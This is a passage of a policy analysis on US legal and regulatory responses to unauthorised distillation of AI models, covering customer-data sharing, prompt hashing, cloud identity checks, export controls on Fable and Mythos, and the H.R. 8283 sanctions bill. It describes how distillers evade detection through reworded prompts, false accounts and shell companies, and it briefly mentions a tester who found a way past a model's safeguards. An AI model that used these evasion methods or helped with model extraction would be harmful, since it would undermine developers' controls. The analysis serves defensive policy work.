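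### The Stored Communications Act

Even with an antitrust exemption, privacy law could still limit what companies may reveal about their customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids covered service providers from disclosing the content of customers' communications. It also restricts them from giving the government customer records, such as names and payment details, but places fewer limits on sharing those records with private companies.

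Anthropic would therefore have a stronger legal case for sending Google a list of suspicious internet addresses than for sending it the prompts. Sending the same list to the NSA would be harder to justify than sending it to Google. Contracts can restrict sharing more than the act does, as when cloud providers promise to keep prompts from model developers.

One of the act's exceptions allows disclosures needed to protect "the rights or property of the provider". If Anthropic asks Amazon for help tracing accounts that are distilling Claude, it can argue that it is protecting its own property. The argument is weaker if OpenAI closes a distiller's accounts and then warns Google that the same customer may try Gemini next, because the warning mainly protects Google. OpenAI could reply that it benefits from a system in which Google sends it similar warnings, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether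 the exception covers sharing across the industry.

CNAS wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that companies may exchange account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and coded versions of prompts. The agencies can explain how they interpret the legal exceptions but cannot widen them, and a court could disagree with their interpretation. A company could also use its terms of service to ask customers to consent to disclosure, though a hospital or bank might refuse.

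### Matching hashed prompts

The coded prompts in CNAS's proposal are called hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group, share hashes of terrorist content so that a platform can recognise and remove material that another platform has already found. CNAS proposes a similar database for suspicious prompts.

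Suppose Anthropic and Amazon each notice a grading instruction that hundreds of accounts have used. Each company hashes the instruction and submits the resulting code to the database. The codes below are invented and shortened.

| Company | Instruction | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mark this program out of ten and explain each deduction. | 4c91 |
| Amazon | Mark this program out of ten and explain each deduction. | 4c91 |
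| Google | Grade this program out of ten and explain each deduction. | e07d |

Anthropic and Amazon know from the match that the same instruction has appeared on both services, though neither has sent the other the text. They could then compare the dates and the number of accounts involved. The match does not show who sent the instruction or why. Two universities, for example, might have copied it from the same teaching guide.

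Google's version differs by one word, so its code is completely different and the database finds no match. A distiller could have a language model write thousands of versions of the instruction at little cost. The distillation prompt Anthropic gave as an example arrived in many variations, and exact matching would have missed most of them. The companies would also have to separate the instruction from the program being graded, because the program changes with every request.

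Terrorist videos are easier to match than prompts because people often repost the same file. Companies could use a looser method that gives similar texts similar hashes, but it would produce more false matches and reveal more about what customers wrote. Even an exact hash does not completely hide a short or predictable prompt, since anyone with access to the database can hash a guess and check whether it appears there.

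Hashes would therefore catch careless distillers and those who reuse templates. Companies would learn more about more careful distillers by comparing payment details, servers and when groups of accounts become active, though these signals also reveal the most about customers.

### Rivals, mistakes and surveillance

The companies that would share warnings also compete for customers, and they forbid customers to train competing models. A start-up that distils Claude without permission could lose access to GPT and Gemini as well if Anthropic passed on its name. If the practice is as common among American start-ups as Lambert says, sharing names could affect many companies besides Chinese laboratories.

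Much depends on the definition of a distiller. CNAS counts only distillation for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction. Meserole describes the threat as distillation "at industrial scale and outside a model provider's terms of service", which could include an American competitor. The July bill's list of countries would limit the risk of covering American competitors, but it would introduce uncertainty about who controls an account.

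An agreement to refuse a customer is more dangerous to competition than an exchange of facts. If Anthropic tells Google that certain accounts share a payment card, Google can check its own records and decide what to do. If the two companies agree that neither will serve the customer, they may be organising a boycott.

The July bill would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the release of a dangerous model. The Just Security article argues that such an agreement could slow distillation, because a laboratory denied access to one company's new model can otherwise distil a comparable model from another. It concedes that the agreement could resemble a restriction on output, which courts may treat as illegal in itself. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, and the department could ask a court to stop them. Even with this review, customers might wait longer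 for better models if a few large suppliers agreed to hold them back.

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. A business that Anthropic wrongly bans can now move to OpenAI, but a shared warning might lead OpenAI to turn it away too. If several providers responded to one mistaken warning by secretly weakening their answers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, the business would have no decision to appeal and no unaffected provider's answers for comparison.

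The Forum's public descriptions of its scheme do not mention a way for customers to see or correct what members share about them. Members could reduce the harm to customers by treating a warning only as a reason to investigate, deleting old warnings and telling every recipient when one proves wrong. They could also let a customer appeal after its account is closed, when secrecy matters less.

Privacy is harder to protect because companies have to examine many innocent customers to find the suspicious ones. CNAS would exclude legitimate users' personal information from the sharing, but a company may not know which users are legitimate until it compares their details with another company's. Someone who bought access from a transfer station for help with homework could share an account, a server and a payment card with a distiller.

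Government involvement increases the risk to customers' privacy, since the NSA is an intelligence agency and prompts can contain medical, legal or political information. CNAS mainly wants the NSA to send information to companies, which is less risky than companies sending customer data to the NSA. But an agency that supplies the names behind suspicious accounts may want to know what else those accounts did. Companies could require a court order before answering, except in an emergency. That would slow some investigations, but it would prevent a voluntary scheme against distillation from becoming an easy way to obtain customers' prompts.

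## US rules that would make cloud providers identify their customers

Comparing account records helps companies less when the names on the accounts are false. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was aimed at hackers rather than people distilling AI models, and it has apparently never become binding, but it shows what such a requirement would involve.

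### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to carry out two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It required the department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud infrastructure, because hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

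Each cloud company would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have to verify the identity of its foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Companies could choose their own methods, as long as they could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The bureau did not ask them to check national identity numbers because it considered doing so unduly burdensome.

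A company that could not verify a customer might refuse to open the account, or monitor the account more closely while trying again. It would have to tell the department each year how often this had happened. It would also need a way to help honest customers who failed the check.

American resellers of cloud infrastructure would have the same duties, though they could adopt a cloud company's programme instead of writing their own. Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standard, and the cloud company would have to enforce it. If the company received evidence that a foreign reseller was not checking its customers, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

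A cloud company would also have to report any foreign customer that used its servers to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run, but it would not have to describe the training data. The department could therefore learn that a Chinese laboratory was training a large model in Virginia without learning that the model was being trained on Claude's answers.

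The proposal would also let the commerce secretary bar American clouds from serving a particular foreign person or customers from a whole country, or set conditions for serving them. The secretary would first have to investigate and find a pattern of "malicious cyber-enabled activities". The bureau lists the theft of intellectual property among the abuses that led to the proposal, so the government might try to include distillation. Most of the proposal, however, concerns hacking, espionage and attacks on infrastructure.

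The secretary could exempt a cloud company from the identity checks if it followed good security practices to deter abuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run automated abuse checks, so they would qualify more easily than a small hosting company. The exemption could therefore cover the companies that sell Claude and GPT, even though their abuse checks do not always leave text that can be searched later.

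A company that violated the rule could face civil penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and criminal charges if it did so knowingly. The bureau's definition of knowledge includes the wilful avoidance of facts, so a company could not protect itself by refusing to look.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the foreign-reseller checks and training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the time, so the department could presumably still use it to finalize the identity-check requirements.

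### Rented servers and hosted models

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networks and can run software "that is not predefined". It therefore seems to cover renting a server from Amazon, on which the customer can install almost anything, but not buying Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where the customer sends text to a model that is already running.

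That reading is not certain, because the bureau wanted a broad definition and included proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for their customers. The bureau was probably thinking of ordinary network proxies, but a lawyer could argue that an aggregator such as OpenRouter also fits, because it passes on its customers' requests.

| What a foreign customer buys | Would the seller have to verify the customer? |
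|---|---|
| A server from a US cloud, to train a model | Yes |
| A server from a US cloud, to run a transfer station | Yes, but only the operator, not the operator's customers |
| Claude, through a cloud account that can also rent servers | Probably, because of the type of account |
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Probably not |
| Claude, through OpenRouter | Unclear |

Cloud companies often sell servers and models under one account. When a foreign customer signed up, Amazon could hardly know whether they would only ever use Bedrock, its AI model service, so it would probably verify everyone. A cloud company that wanted to avoid this could create a separate type of account for models alone.

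Identifying the people who rent servers for transfer stations could also help investigators. Today a developer that finds a relay often knows only its internet address, but under the proposal an American host would have a verified name for the operator. However, the relays that Team Cymru found were spread over hundreds of hosting networks, and the rule would apply only to the American companies among them. The bureau also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of a US provider, though a subsidiary might still count as a foreign reseller.

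### The case for customer checks

Researchers had proposed know-your-customer checks for a different purpose, to find out who was building the most powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time. Companies that rent out computing power would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would hire people who could design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

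A threshold based on computing power would exempt most customers from identity checks, but it would also miss people who collect Claude's answers, because each of their accounts uses so little. The Commerce proposal would instead cover every foreign customer, including those on free trials.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for companies that rent out computing. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store high-level information about who used how much computing. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some facts about what customers are doing. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules. The paper compares these roles to the duties of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks, which must act against money laundering.

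A company could do much of this work without reading its customers' data. It already has billing records and basic measurements of how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think it could use these to distinguish training a model from the everyday use of a finished one, and to estimate how much computing a job has used. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days.

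These measurements would not reveal distillation. Heim and colleagues say that a cloud company cannot currently verify the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, the company could not tell a laboratory that trained on Claude's answers from one that trained on textbooks.

Distillation can also take much less computing than training a model from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the amount Lambert's team used for Olmo 3, would therefore take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-thousandth as many as the training run in the previous example. A threshold meant for the largest training runs would not cover it, unless the laboratory had also pre-trained the model on the same cloud.

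Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but they add that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate such companies. The big clouds already perform parts of three of these roles for hosted models by protecting the weights, keeping some records and suspending accounts. Verification is less developed, at least for ordinary accounts. Companies told the bureau in 2021 that clouds had no uniform practice for new customers but normally required an email address and a means of payment.

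Better verification could make other defences more effective, even if some distillers got past it. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter used almost 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 requests per account per day. If identity checks had left its operators with only 1,000 convincing identities, each account would have had to send 640 requests a day, and a limit on individual accounts would have had some chance of stopping the campaign.

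### Objections to the proposal

The companies that would have to run the checks objected. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department it had "grave concerns". It predicted harm to a wide range of companies, to internet users who value the privacy and security of their information, and ultimately to US national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, supports the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

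The bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. Its estimates ranged from 25 large providers to 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud infrastructure. About 99% of the telecommunications resellers have 500 or fewer employees.

A large company could manage the paperwork. The bureau expected a manager to spend two weeks writing an identification programme, up to two weeks on each update and about three weeks educating foreign resellers. Providers would also have to collect and verify the details of each new foreign account, so the cost of checks would rise with the number of customers. A small host, like an aggregator, could spend more on checking a customer than that customer brings in.

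Privacy concerns apply to Americans as well as foreigners. A cloud company would have to collect basic details from all its customers to find out which ones were foreign. It would have to keep its verification records for two years after a customer closed an account or last used it. The bureau would require companies to secure the records and restrict their staff's access to them, but someone could still steal them. The risk would be greatest for people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents who run websites from American servers.

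Determined distillers could get round the checks in several ways. People already defeat such checks by using recruited stand-ins and stolen keys. Some companies warned the bureau in 2021 that hackers were skilled enough to avoid identity verification.

Shell companies would be another way around the proposed rule, which would have cloud companies identify individuals who own at least 25% of a customer. Suppose that a Beijing company with five equal shareholders owns all of a firm in Singapore. Each shareholder indirectly owns 20% of the firm, which is below the threshold. The cloud company would then have to work out who exercised "substantial control", a term the bureau was still asking for help defining. Anthropic's own rule covers ownership by companies, so it would exclude this firm if Anthropic knew who owned it.

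Strict rules could also drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers, an objection some commenters raised to the secretary's power to block customers or countries. A business in Jakarta might prefer a supplier that the US government could not order to cut it off. Heim and colleagues, who support more oversight, accept that it could affect American companies' sales abroad and push AI work to countries with weaker rules.

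In their comment on the proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they wanted the bureau not to require reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a laboratory could avoid a report by renting its computing from a European or Asian company.

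The objections about evasion are strongest when the customer is a well-funded laboratory, which can afford shell companies and purchased identities. Small resellers have less money for these, and each false identity adds to their costs. Identity checks would therefore probably put more pressure on resellers than on laboratories, unless the laboratories depend on resellers for their accounts.

### Whether using a model is an export

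The 2024 proposal would not, by itself, stop a Chinese company from renting American servers, because a customer that gave its real name and passed the check could keep renting them. Export law can forbid a service outright, but only if using a computer or a model over the internet counts as an export.

For many years, the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. The bureau also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. People who send questions to Claude normally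 receive none of these.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau placed controls on the weights of some advanced models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, the bureau warned that supplying advanced chips to a foreign cloud could still require a licence if the supplier knew that the cloud would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover queries to existing models.

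In January 2026 the bureau issued a rule that lets companies apply to export certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer, such as a Chinese data centre, must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An American cloud that sells Claude has no comparable duty to check its customers while the 2024 proposal remains unfinished.

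Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority over remote use. The House passed H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export controls to foreign persons who access a controlled item through a network connection such as the internet, according to an official summary reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*.

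The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a bill of the same name from Republican Senator David McCormick, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as still in committee. Like the AI Cyber Defense Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

The bill would give the department a new power and let it decide how to use it. To control access to a model through an API, the department would still have to establish that the model, or something a user reaches through it, was a controlled item. A cloud company or aggregator would then need to know who its customers were, where they were and who owned them.

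### The June order against Fable and Mythos

The department tried to control access to two models, Fable and Mythos, without waiting for Congress. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic would need a licence to give access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its US offices.

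Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Better customer records might have reduced the disruption. But to keep the models available under the June order, Anthropic would have had to make Americans show that they were not foreign. That check would have been more intrusive than the 2024 proposal, which would not require cloud providers to verify American customers.

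The government was concerned about hacking, not distillation. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A company that had tested Fable told officials about a way past the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the company was reportedly Amazon. If so, a cloud provider helped police a model by reporting a weakness to the government, although no customer-identification rule required it to.

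Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

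Both grounds require the department to show that it is controlling an item covered by export law. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but they never leave the servers when a customer uses an API. Controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use certain other items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but most of Claude's answers would not.
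- **Any use of the model.** This would explain a complete ban on foreign users, but it conflicts with the department's long-standing treatment of hosted software.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible but doubts that it justifies such a broad ban. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic's filters could block the dangerous answers, the government would have little reason to forbid the harmless ones.

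Mayer Brown notes that the bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website, and that the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if the department already had this power. It also notes that the second ground concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order applied to foreigners everywhere. They all needed the same licence to use Fable, whatever they used it for.

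These are good reasons to doubt the order, though no court appears to have ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it on 30 June, while the dispute was still at an early stage. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that it did so after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, although some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier.

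The order's effect on cloud companies is less clear. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, and the regulation he cited works by informing a particular person that they need a licence. AWS withdrew the models because Anthropic asked it to, so Anthropic's obligation and its agreements with cloud providers were enough to remove the models from Bedrock, whether or not the order also bound Amazon.

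A cloud provider that refused would still have taken a serious legal risk, and few companies would want to test the law in court for the sake of two models. US export law generally forbids anyone to transfer or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Amazon might have broken this rule by continuing to serve foreigners if the department was right that remote access was an export. Otherwise, it would have broken no export law.

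The same theory would have large consequences for distillation. CNAS found in June that the department did not treat a model's answers as controlled items. The order departed from that position for two models and lasted 18 days. If the department applied the theory generally, any cloud or aggregator that answered a request from Shanghai could need an export licence, and a false name on the account would be evidence in an export case as well as a breach of contract.

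Some members of Congress wanted to know whether the department planned to do this. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other developers had received similar orders, and whether a general control would go through public comment and review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department can therefore act quickly against one company, but cloud providers have no published standard for judging which models or customers might be next.

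### Chinese companies and data centres abroad

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule restricting remote access to computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, though it does not explicitly restrict access to models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

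The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network. A cloud provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each of two linked data centres.

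This rule also requires data centres, exporters and chip foundries to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. The shell company in Singapore would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in Beijing, even though none of the parent's shareholders owns 25%. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

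How the rule applies to a hosted model is less certain. When a cloud runs Claude for a customer, the model runs on the cloud's chips, so the cloud arguably provides computing to that customer. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which suggests that it intended the rule to cover more than the training of models. But a customer would have to keep hundreds of advanced chips busy to reach the limit, far more than a typical account in a distillation campaign would use. A transfer station would also hide its Chinese customers from the data centre.

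Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services without fully overturning it. It also formally abolishes the unenforced control on model weights. Chinese laboratories may therefore find it harder to rent chips abroad, while US export law still has no general control on the answers they buy from American models. If Lambert is right that they distil those models partly because they lack computing power, the rule could give them more reason to do so.

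The rule also appears to leave a gap inside the United States, because it regulates the supply of chips to data centres overseas. Export law would not necessarily stop a Chinese-owned company from renting the same chips in Virginia. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to that company.

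## The US bill to list and sanction companies that copy models

US export law does not generally stop a Chinese laboratory from buying an American model's answers. A bill in the House of Representatives would not change that, but it would let the government punish foreign companies that use those answers to train models without the owner's permission. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

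In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) closely follows the April text but puts the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. The House passed its defence bill in July, according to the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions has the name of Huizenga's bill, though one, "Other Matters", could contain parts of it.

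The Lobby lists H.R. 8283 itself as still waiting for a vote of the full House. In mid-November, the student magazine article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, alone or as part of another bill. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it, but they would have to start over in committee.

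### What counts as an attack

The bill's term for unauthorised distillation is a "model extraction attack". In both the April and June texts, this means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The customer must also do at least one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls, such as identity checks or country restrictions
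- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's output to develop or train other models.

The definition has no minimum number of requests. If a university team in Shanghai used a VPN to get around Anthropic's country restrictions, collected 5,000 answers and trained a small model on them, it would meet the definition just as a laboratory with 25,000 false accounts would.

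The government could infer the customer's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, a focus on particular skills, and timing that matches the development of another model. It would not have to find the answers in a rival's training data. Anthropic used similar evidence when it matched MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's product roadmap. Volume and a focus on one skill are weaker evidence because honest businesses can show both.

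The bill protects only models that Americans own and whose weights are not public. Claude would still qualify on Amazon Bedrock because Anthropic authorised Amazon to host it. GPT-oss-20b, one of the models that Moonshot allegedly used, would not qualify because OpenAI published its weights. The bill also excludes any training that the owner permits, such as Apple's use of Gemini.

### Who could face penalties

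The penalties apply only to an "entity of concern". The term includes any foreign person or company that is located in a country of concern, has a parent company with headquarters there, or acts under the direction of such a company. Russia and China (including Hong Kong and Macau) are countries of concern, and the government could add others that are under a US arms embargo.

A further category covers any foreign person or company that carries out a model extraction attack. It requires no link to a country of concern, although CNAS describes the bill's entities of concern as having one. A start-up in Paris that trained a model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would therefore qualify. The bill covers only foreigners, so a start-up in Texas that did the same would not.

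The bill also covers a "fraudulent account network provider", a foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts to entities of concern when a developer's location rules would otherwise shut them out. Many transfer stations would qualify. Despite the name, the operator need not have committed fraud, and its customers need not be distilling anything. Selling a student in Shanghai a share of a fully paid Claude subscription could be enough, because being in China makes the student an entity of concern. The bill has an exception intended for services that disguise people's locations so they can express themselves freely online.

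Resellers outside China are harder to reach. The initial assessment would identify only account providers that are themselves entities of concern. An independent reseller in Singapore might not be one, since providing accounts is arguably different from carrying out an attack. Later assessments would not have this limit, so the government could still consider the reseller for the Entity List, but the bill's financial sanctions would apply only to entities of concern.

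### How the definitions differ

The Frontier Model Forum defines adversarial distillation by its effects and the actor's intent. As CNAS summarises it, this definition covers malicious actors who extract a model's capabilities without the accompanying safety measures, often by breaking the model's terms of service. CNAS's own definition covers only extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or an entity under that adversary's jurisdiction or direction. The House Select Committee on China has proposed a narrower definition that lists specific access violations.

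The differences matter most for small projects and for companies outside China.

| Case | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing laboratory collects 28 million answers through false accounts | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A Shanghai university team evades a country restriction and trains on 5,000 answers | Possibly | Probably too small | Covered |
| A Paris start-up trains on millions of Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms | Possibly | Not covered | Covered |
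| A Texas start-up does the same | Possibly | Not covered | An attack, but without penalties |

CNAS included the words "at scale" to leave out minor violations. Adding them to the bill would spare the university team. The bill would still cover a large laboratory that spread its requests across many accounts, as long as the government counted those accounts together.

The bill has one practical advantage over CNAS's definition, because it defines the conduct separately from the actor. A developer that did not know who controlled a group of suspicious accounts could report an attack and leave the government to establish whether an entity of concern was responsible. Under CNAS's definition, nobody could call the activity adversarial distillation until they knew whom it served.

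### From assessment to sanctions

Under the June text, Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to identify attackers and account providers. Some later steps have their own deadlines.

| Deadline after enactment | Action |
|---|---|
| 180 days | Commerce completes its assessment |
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress and publishes guidance for industry |
| 210 days | A committee of government agencies votes on additions to the Entity List |
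| Annually for three years | Commerce updates its report to Congress |

The assessment would estimate the number of attacks in the previous two calendar years and examine whether foreign governments helped. It would also compare ways of detecting distillation, locate account providers' offices and data centres where possible, and set out a plan for working with allies. Just Security hopes the assessment would show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, because the public debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. Measuring that dependence would still be difficult without access to the laboratories' training data.

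Commerce would have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed an attack in the past year. It could keep the list on its website for up to five years. A transfer station that only supplied accounts would not be listed but could face other penalties.

As written, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that occur after Commerce has finished its first assessment. Commerce could take up to 180 days to finish it, and the agencies would have to vote within 30 days on any new attacks it had found. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would not require a vote. The limit may be meant to give laboratories a chance to stop the attacks before facing penalties, or it may be a drafting mistake.

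Commerce can add companies to the Entity List without the bill, but it has been slow to do so over distillation. As of mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight model company on those grounds (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the company. These sanctions could apply to attacks that happened before the assessment. The bill exempts humanitarian aid and US intelligence and law enforcement work.

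Neither the April nor the June text requires the government to add anyone to the Entity List or impose sanctions. Just Security defends this discretion because automatic sanctions would leave the government less to bargain with. Officials could withhold these penalties if a laboratory closed its false accounts and made verifiable commitments. But discretion also allows the government to do nothing, and sceptics point to a long history of weak US responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

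### What clouds and resellers would have to do

The bill would not directly require American cloud platforms or aggregators to check their customers, look for distillation or report it. Commerce's guidance would describe good ways to detect and prevent attacks, but companies would not have to follow it.

Commerce would also have to create a confidential channel for model owners to report attacks. The channel is not designed for companies that host other people's models. Amazon could use it to report an attack on its own Nova models, but it does not own Claude, so it is unclear whether it could report a campaign against Claude on Bedrock. Even if it could, the bill does not override the Stored Communications Act or Amazon's privacy promises to customers. The committee's version would also have Commerce share threat information with American model owners, according to the Congressional Budget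 Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

Cloud platforms would take on duties indirectly, once the government penalised a company. The Congressional Budget Office expects that some American businesses would have to monitor and report foreign transactions and block sanctioned companies' assets. It assumes that few businesses would be affected and puts their total costs well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats such a burden as significant. It estimates that the government would spend $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five full-time employees.

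Just Security, which supports the bill, gives more weight to the burden on particular companies. Cloud platforms, API intermediaries and companies that host models would have to screen for listed laboratories and their affiliates. That burden would depend heavily on which companies the government listed, because Alibaba, for example, has many more commercial relationships than a small AI laboratory.

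Being on the Entity List might not cut a laboratory off from Claude, because export controls do not generally cover a model's answers, as CNAS notes. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. An American cloud provider might still refuse to serve a listed laboratory because of the legal and reputational risk, even if the law didn't require it to. Blocking sanctions would be much stronger than a listing, because they would forbid the provider to serve the laboratory at all.

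The bill most directly threatens foreign resellers. A small operator in China may have no American property to freeze, but sanctions would also make it illegal for American hosting and payment companies to deal with the operator. Sanctions would have little effect on payments within China.

### An emergency order

CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency over adversarial distillation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, without waiting for Congress. The resulting order could bar American cloud and AI companies from serving designated foreign companies but allow other business with them. For more serious cases, it could impose full blocking sanctions.

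CNAS proposes starting with blocking sanctions on the intermediaries in documented campaigns and a ban on providing AI and cloud services to the Chinese laboratories. The State Department would tell Beijing and the laboratories what conduct would lead to harsher measures. If the laboratories continued, they would face blocking sanctions too.

A service ban fits the offence better than blocking sanctions. It would deny Alibaba access to Claude and American servers without disrupting purchases from its online shops. It would also put a heavier duty on cloud platforms than H.R. 8283 does, because they would have to make sure they were not serving a designated company.

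Cloud providers would have to know who owned their customers, which is harder than checking customers' names against a government list. CNAS would extend blocking sanctions to subsidiaries under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, which adds together the stakes of all blocked owners. If one blocked company owned 30% of a firm in Singapore and another owned 25%, Americans would have to treat the firm as blocked, but a cloud provider that looked only for a single majority owner would miss it.

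Aggregators would face the same problem with less information about their customers. Anthropic could screen OpenRouter but not the customer behind a request, so OpenRouter would have to screen that customer itself. An emergency order could therefore force aggregators to identify at least some of their customers, even if no rule explicitly required identity checks.

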